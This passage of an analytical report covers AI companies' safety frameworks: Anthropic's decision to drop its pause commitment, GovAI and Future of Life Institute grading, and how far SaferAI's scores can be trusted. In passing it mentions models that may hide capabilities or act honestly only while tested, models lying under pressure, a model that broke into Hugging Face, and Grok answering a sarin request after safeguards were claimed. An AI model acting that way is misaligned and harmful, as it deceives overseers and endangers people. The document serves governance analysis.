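The roadmap is a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable, not as "hard commitments". By 2 April it had met two of them by launching its "moonshot" security research projects and writing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both goals were to start or describe work, so meeting them is weak evidence that Anthropic's models became safer, though the company replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

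Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, which would be relevant to SaferAI's criteria for oversight and external audit. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

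The threshold for AI research also became more exact. In version 3.4, Anthropic says a model can reach it if it replaces all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation could plausibly explain the doubling. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9, or 81 times. This definition is much clearer than most companies offer, but it also sets a much higher bar than the work of one entry-level researcher.

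### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It gave up its promise to pause because it expected to face this choice, though it concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen".

The company also argued that the old policy gave it a reason to deny that its models had become dangerous. Reaching a higher threshold could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause, and Anthropic itself decided whether a model had reached it. This worry seems realistic given what Anthropic said on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective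 judgments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to give the public an affirmative case for the model's safety. It had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and it released one on 10 February.

A critic could point out that Anthropic removed a threshold just when its models were getting close to it, much as xAI had. The important difference is that Anthropic explained its decision at length. When crossing a threshold has milder consequences for a company, the company has less reason to hide the crossing, but announcing it also does less to protect anyone.

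Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended the change in more detail in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had said the company might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. But he acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

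Karnofsky is right about the earlier texts, though the exception used to be much narrower. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". In version 2.0, Anthropic broadened the exception to cases where any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Some people had understood the promise differently. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at LessWrong complained that Anthropic employees, in conversation, had not described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. The commenter did not fault Karnofsky, whose own earlier statements had mentioned escape clauses. One commenter's recollection is weak evidence, but Karnofsky's admission is consistent with it. Many people who relied on Anthropic's promise evidently hadn't read the footnotes, which they needed to do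 to know how firm it was.

### GovAI's assessment and the case against

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund assessed version 3.0 for GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. Their first reaction was fairly negative, but they became more positive as they studied the policy. They thought Anthropic had three options:

1. It could keep the pause commitment and honor it, which would mean falling behind its competitors.
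2. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot.
3. It could drop the commitment, say why, and offer something else in return.

They preferred the third option because they would rather have a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't fulfill. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and a new promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. Existing safeguards stayed in place.

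They also list many concerns, however. Without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps regulators, but publishing a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and justifies going ahead anyway probably won't. A pause would also have convincingly signaled that the danger was serious, and might have pushed others to act. And Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

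The less likely Anthropic was to keep the promise, the stronger the argument for dropping it. If the chance was close to zero, little was lost. But OpenAI's slowdown over Astra in August 2026 suggests that such clauses can affect what a company does, and it counts against assuming that no company would ever stop. This is only modest evidence, because the Hugging Face breach was another reason for the slowdown.

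The three options Williams and Freund give also leave out some possibilities. They themselves suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. Anthropic could also have kept the pause commitment and specified exactly what a competitor would have to do to release Anthropic from it.

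That would have preserved the old default, which the rewrite reversed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors had weaker ones. For the more demanding measures, it now starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules give the same result when everyone knows what competitors are doing. When that is uncertain, as it usually is, the old rule kept the stronger safeguards in place, while the new one doesn't require them.

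### Why the grade still rose

The FLI panel severely criticized version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute recommended that the company reverse it. Anthropic's grade nevertheless rose from C+ to B-, the highest any company received for its framework.

The biggest reason may be that the panel considered Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework as well as version 3.2 of the policy. The framework defines large-scale harm with numbers, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It has two tiers for each of four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic had left several of these risks out of its better-known policy.

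The reviewers' praise supports this explanation. They called Anthropic's framework the most detailed and mentioned its definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and threat modeling. Anthropic had just removed the escalating safety levels from its main policy, so the risk tiers they praised were probably those in the compliance framework. They also praised the Responsible Scaling Officer and the outside reviews of procedure, but version 2.2 already had both, so they can't explain an improvement. The outside reviews of Risk Reports, however, were new.

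The grading method allowed these additions to outweigh the lost promise. A pause commitment is a small part of the four indicators, and each reviewer could decide how much it mattered. A reviewer who already saw the old commitment as conditional would have deducted little for its removal. If another reviewer saw it as the foundation of the whole policy and deducted a lot, averaging would have reduced the effect on the grade. Trager's arrival could also have changed the grade if the earlier average was close to the boundary.

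So the higher grade isn't good evidence that version 3.0 is a better policy than version 2.2. The institute could test this by asking the same reviewers to grade each version on its own, without the compliance framework. On SaferAI's criteria, version 3.0 would probably score lower on pausing, coverage of risks and safeguards specified in advance, but higher on outside review. A company that drops a demanding commitment can make up the lost points by publishing more.

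### The wider retreat from pause commitments

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would treat Anthropic's rewrite as permission to weaken their own pause commitments. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had done so. But much of the weakening came before the rewrite. Anthropic broadened its exception for competitors in October 2024, OpenAI added one in April 2025, and Google DeepMind followed that September. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, all three companies' safeguards already depended to some extent on what the others did. The rewrite made this more obvious, and Anthropic may have influenced its competitors more through the 2024 exception than through version 3.0.

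Some of the same companies have since endorsed the idea of pausing together. In its July report, the institute noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. No company offered to go first, and each proposal would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The proposals also didn't define what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide. Graders had already found these details missing from many of the companies' own frameworks.

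## How far the scores can be trusted

The median framework in the SaferAI study scored 18%. In Stelling and colleagues' view, a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. Readers who go further and conclude that the typical AI company manages catastrophic risk badly are assuming that a framework describes what the company really does, that the criteria measure practices that make people safer, that other graders would give similar marks, and that the weights match the importance of each practice.

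### Promises and conduct

If a company does less than its framework promises, its score is too high. A low score could be unfair only if the company follows good practices that it never wrote down.

xAI is the best-known example of a company breaking its promises. In May 2024 it signed the Seoul commitments, which include being open about what its models can do and how it assesses their risks. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that xAI did not respond when asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

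Stelling and colleagues treat this as a failure to keep a commitment in xAI's framework. But the framework was still a draft in July, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, says xAI had not implemented it. The breach of the Seoul commitments is clearer. xAI published the model card in August with the final framework. In the model card, it relied on safeguards to keep Grok 4 from helping with biological and chemical weapons. According to the post, the model was still answering a direct request for instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent, after xAI had claimed these safeguards were in place. It stopped about a week later.

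xAI's reporting has improved since then. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, says that it complies with California's SB 53. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers tests of a newer model under that framework, including tests for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In July 2026, however, the FLI panel still found no data on whether xAI's models could automate AI research, and no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

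Google DeepMind was also late with a safety report. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that the company made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available as a "preview" and published a six-page model card three weeks later. The lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. In this case the company's framework was a fairly good guide to its conduct, because it did not commit Google DeepMind to publishing such reports. Google DeepMind scored 25% for telling the public about risks, while xAI scored 75%, although it had taken more than a month to publish anything about Grok 4.

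*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) checked an older set of promises more systematically, comparing companies' conduct with pledges they had made to the US government. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) summarizes its finding that companies kept their pledges inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarks for AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. Computer security is also the subject that safety frameworks cover in most detail, so a detailed passage may be weak evidence of what a company does. But outsiders can check for a watermark much more easily than they can inspect a company's security, so some of the poor results on security may only reflect secrecy.

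No comparable study appears to have checked all twelve safety frameworks against what the companies do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* says it often remains unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. The FLI Index compares policy with conduct on whistleblowing. Its reviewers thought Meta's written policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The Future of Life Institute can't verify companies' official reports, so even here it has to assume they are truthful.

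There is also evidence that companies follow good practices their frameworks leave out. Google DeepMind and Meta both gave METR access to internal models, though neither had committed to this in its framework. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME in July 2025 that Google scored low despite doing some good safety research, because it made few solid commitments. Stelling and colleagues defend grading companies this way by arguing that their criteria cover things companies ought to document publicly. That is a fair reason to criticize a vague framework, but it doesn't show that the company is careless. The researchers acknowledge that, without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a careful company with a thin document from a careless one.

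### A good score with bad thresholds

SaferAI's criteria mostly test whether a framework describes a process, and a company can describe a process that doesn't work. Suppose the invented company from the discussion of risk tolerance raises its capability threshold from 60% of the hacking tasks to 95%, although its experts still believe 60% is enough to be dangerous. The framework would still have a numerical tolerance, a measurable trigger, a target for safeguards and a promise to pause.

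The company then releases a model that solves 90% of the tasks, which is below the threshold, so no extra safeguards apply. All 20 criminal groups get the help they want, and the yearly chance of at least one successful attack is about 18%, compared with the company's stated limit of 1%.

Graders could take off marks if the company gave no reason for choosing 95%. But the company could argue, for example, that criminals need a model that almost never makes mistakes. To check this, the graders would need evidence about how criminals actually use models, which public frameworks rarely contain. Stelling and colleagues say that their method cannot detect a threshold that is too high.

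xAI's framework of August 2025 contains a real example. The company would accept the risk of losing control of a model if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to a plain question. In one test the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a customer asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The threshold has a number and comes from a known test, which are properties that graders look for. Yet evasive answers don't count as dishonest. A model that lied in 49% of cases and dodged the question in the other 51% would pass without a single honest answer.

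The AI Lab Watch post raises the more basic objection that MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether the model has aims of its own. A model with such aims might behave honestly throughout a test to get released.

About a week after publishing the framework, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the model was less capable of causing harm than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The framework made no exception for either reason. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI only 10% for numerical capability thresholds, but its overall score for risk analysis and evaluation was 21%, the same as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. The AI Lab Watch post considered both of those companies much better than xAI at testing their models.

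Stelling and colleagues assume that better frameworks go with lower risk, but nobody appears to have tested whether companies with higher scores have fewer serious incidents. Twelve companies are too few for a convincing test, and the most capable developers have more ways to cause an incident. OpenAI has the second-highest score, and its models broke into Hugging Face. A company with weaker models could have a much worse framework and no serious incidents.

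### Standards from aviation and nuclear power

How alarming a score of 18% is depends on the benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They call it "aspirational" and say that low scores may be natural for a field this young. The score compares a company's framework with that benchmark. It doesn't measure how much of the risk the company has dealt with, or how much it is doing of what is possible today.

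When SaferAI published its first ratings, Campos defended the comparison, telling Chow (2024) that high-risk industries deal with very different objects but manage risk on very similar principles. His argument is most convincing for standards that concern people, because a manager facing a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad test result whether the product is a reactor or a language model. An independent risk officer or auditor can help in both cases.

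Standards that depend on measurement are harder to transfer to AI. Unlike an aircraft part, an AI model might perform better because it is being inspected, and Stelling and colleagues list concealed capabilities among the ways advanced AI could undermine risk management. AI companies also replace their models far more often than airlines replace their fleets, so they have less time to build the record of failures that such standards depend on.

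Some critics want to apply the numerical standards anyway. The Independent reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the FLI panel, has asked companies to prove that the risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million a year, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. No company could come close to proving this with current methods. A supporter of the standard can reply that a company shouldn't build a product it can't show is safe. That is a serious position, but it is about what society should permit, and a grader can't establish it by reading frameworks.

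The lack of an internal auditor is better evidence of negligence than the lack of an estimate of catastrophic risk, because nobody can yet estimate that risk reliably.

### Why graders rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently

Stelling and colleagues placed Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, but other graders put Google DeepMind ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) is the best comparison because it graded safety frameworks separately at about the same time.

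| Grader | What it graded | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI study | Frameworks | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, overall score | Safety practices in general | 20% | 5% |
| FLI Index, winter 2025 | Frameworks | C+ | D+ |
| FLI Index, summer 2026 | Frameworks, including later versions | C | C- |

Much of the disagreement between AI Lab Watch and Stelling and colleagues arises because AI Lab Watch considers research and model cards as well as frameworks, which helps Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues looked only at frameworks. They preferred Meta's more explicit descriptions of threats and its plans for monitoring released models, and they took marks off Google DeepMind for discretionary language.

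They give the same explanation for the difference from the FLI Index, but it doesn't fully account for the framework grades. The FLI panel graded frameworks on indicators that SaferAI had developed, and still put Google DeepMind well ahead. The panel's members could choose their own weights, and they may have been more forgiving of phrases like "if deemed necessary". Their knowledge of Google DeepMind's research may also have influenced how they read its framework.

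SaferAI's ranking of Meta above Google DeepMind also rests on a small difference. Before rounding, the four dimension scores average 21.25% for Meta and 20.5% for Google DeepMind. SaferAI therefore found the two frameworks about equally good, and the real disagreement is over whether there is a large gap between them.

The graders agree on most other comparisons. The winter panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for their frameworks, and Meta and xAI a D+. Of the six pairs of companies with different grades, SaferAI ranks five in the same order, all except Google DeepMind and Meta.

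This agreement is less reassuring because the graders did not work independently. The July 2025 edition of the FLI Index included SaferAI's grades for frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*. For the summer 2026 edition, the FLI panel assigned its own grades, but SaferAI supplied the indicators and shared its evidence. If SaferAI overlooked an important passage, the panel could easily have overlooked it too.

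No published study appears to have measured how closely independent graders agree about safety frameworks. In the SaferAI study, one researcher gave the initial scores for three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably caught mistakes, but reviewers who have already seen a score are likely to stay near it. The study includes no statistic for how much the researchers disagreed at the start. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely its panel agreed either.

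One researcher scored governance and another scored everything else. The reviewers checked that scores were consistent across companies, but they may not have noticed if the governance scorer was more generous. That could explain some of the difference between the peer ceilings for governance (75%) and risk analysis (39%), so comparing companies within one dimension is safer than comparing scores across dimensions.

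Some passages are also hard to fit into the criteria. xAI's August framework says the company will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. That looks like a numerical target for a misuse safeguard, but xAI received 0% on the criterion for such targets. The graders may have treated the figure as a measure of the model instead. Another team could reasonably have given it some credit.

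As a rough estimate, suppose a second team's score for each criterion typically differed from SaferAI's by 12 points, about half the step from 25% to 50%, and that the differences were random. If the 65 criteria had equal weights, most of these differences would cancel out, typically changing a company's overall score by about 1.5 points (12 divided by the square root of 65) and the gap between two companies by about 2. On these assumptions, the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is not meaningful, but OpenAI's nine-point lead over G42 is probably real. A team that was consistently stricter about discretionary language would change the scores more, because its differences wouldn't cancel out.

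To measure agreement properly, two teams would have to grade the same twelve frameworks without seeing each other's work. SaferAI has published its criteria and its reasons for all 780 scores, so another group could do the second grading now.

### Changing the weights

SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, which is simple but hard to justify as a measure of safety. A reader who thinks governance sections are more informative about committees than about safety might want to leave out the governance dimension. The table shows the average of the other three dimensions, calculated from the rounded scores.

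| Company | Published overall score | Without governance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | 32.7% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 29.3% |
| Meta | 21% | 23.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23.3% |
| G42 | 24% | 19.7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16.7% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 16.0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16.0% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 13.0% |
| Magic | 11% | 11.3% |
| Cohere | 8% | 8.0% |
| Naver | 10% | 7.3% |

OpenAI passes Anthropic, Meta ties with Google DeepMind, G42 falls from third place to fifth, and Naver replaces Cohere at the bottom. A less drastic change is enough to put OpenAI first. If the other three dimensions keep equal weights, OpenAI leads whenever governance counts for less than about 19% of the total, compared with the 25% SaferAI chose. Which company comes first therefore depends on a weighting that nobody has shown to be right.

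Other results hold under any weighting of the four dimensions. OpenAI scored higher than nine of the other eleven companies in every dimension, so only Anthropic and G42 could rank above it. No company could reach 50%, because the highest score in any dimension is Anthropic's 49% for governance. Changing the weights of the criteria within each dimension could change these results, but the weights would have to change a lot to give a poor framework a good score.

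Findings about individual criteria don't depend on how the criteria are weighted. Of the twelve companies, nine scored zero for looking for unknown risks before release, and none stated a risk tolerance with a probability. Readers can check the finding about risk tolerance in the companies' frameworks, without trusting SaferAI's judgment.

The FLI Index's overall grade is a plain average of six published section grades, so readers can recalculate it with different section weights. They can't reweight the indicators behind the safety framework grade, because each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts within a section.

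### The graders' interests and the companies' replies

The people who grade safety frameworks generally believe that advanced AI is dangerous and that companies should do much more about it. SaferAI's main funders in 2024 were Founders Pledge, a nonprofit, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Campos and Henry Papadatos, two of the study's authors, also helped write the paper from which SaferAI derived its criteria, so the graders are measuring companies against their own proposal. SaferAI also advised one of those companies, G42.

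The Future of Life Institute campaigns more openly. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that the institute recruited public figures to sign a statement opposing work that could lead to superintelligence, and that its president, Max Tegmark, wants "an FDA for AI" that would require companies to convince experts their models are safe before selling them. One of the Index's 37 indicators measures whether a company has endorsed the superintelligence statement, and another measures whether it answered the institute's survey. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's politics. Both indicators belong to the section on information sharing, so they can affect the overall grade but shouldn't affect the grade for safety frameworks.

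Axios noted that several members of the FLI panel are prominent advocates who share the institute's concerns. Sneha Revanur, for instance, founded the advocacy group Encode, and Encode's Nathan Calvin has publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. The institute says it chose its reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Reviewers with strong opinions can still grade correctly, but their opinions are a good reason to prefer grades that outsiders can check. SaferAI's scores come with quotations and reasoning, which makes them much easier to check than an average of confidential letter grades.

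The companies' published replies have been fairly general, and none of those quoted here identified a score that the graders had got wrong. After SaferAI and FLI released grades in July 2025, Google DeepMind told TIME that the reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". This is true of the SaferAI ratings, which considered only frameworks, but it is a weaker answer to the FLI Index, which also covered research and testing. In December, OpenAI said that it "rigorously" tests its models and continuously strengthens its protections, according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). xAI sent an apparently automatic reply that read "Legacy media lies".

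Mistral, which had no published framework and received an F for that section in July 2026, raised a more substantial objection, telling Axios that the Index penalizes companies that release their model weights. Customers of these companies, it said, decide how to adapt the models and can add safety controls to suit their needs. Mistral also argued that open models guard against a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The criteria don't measure that benefit, so a reader who values it has reason to give less weight to Mistral's overall grade.

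But the objection doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework. Customers who want to misuse a model won't add safety controls, and a company can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A company that releases weights openly therefore has more reason to decide before release which tests a model must pass. Meta, which has also released weights openly, published a framework that does this.
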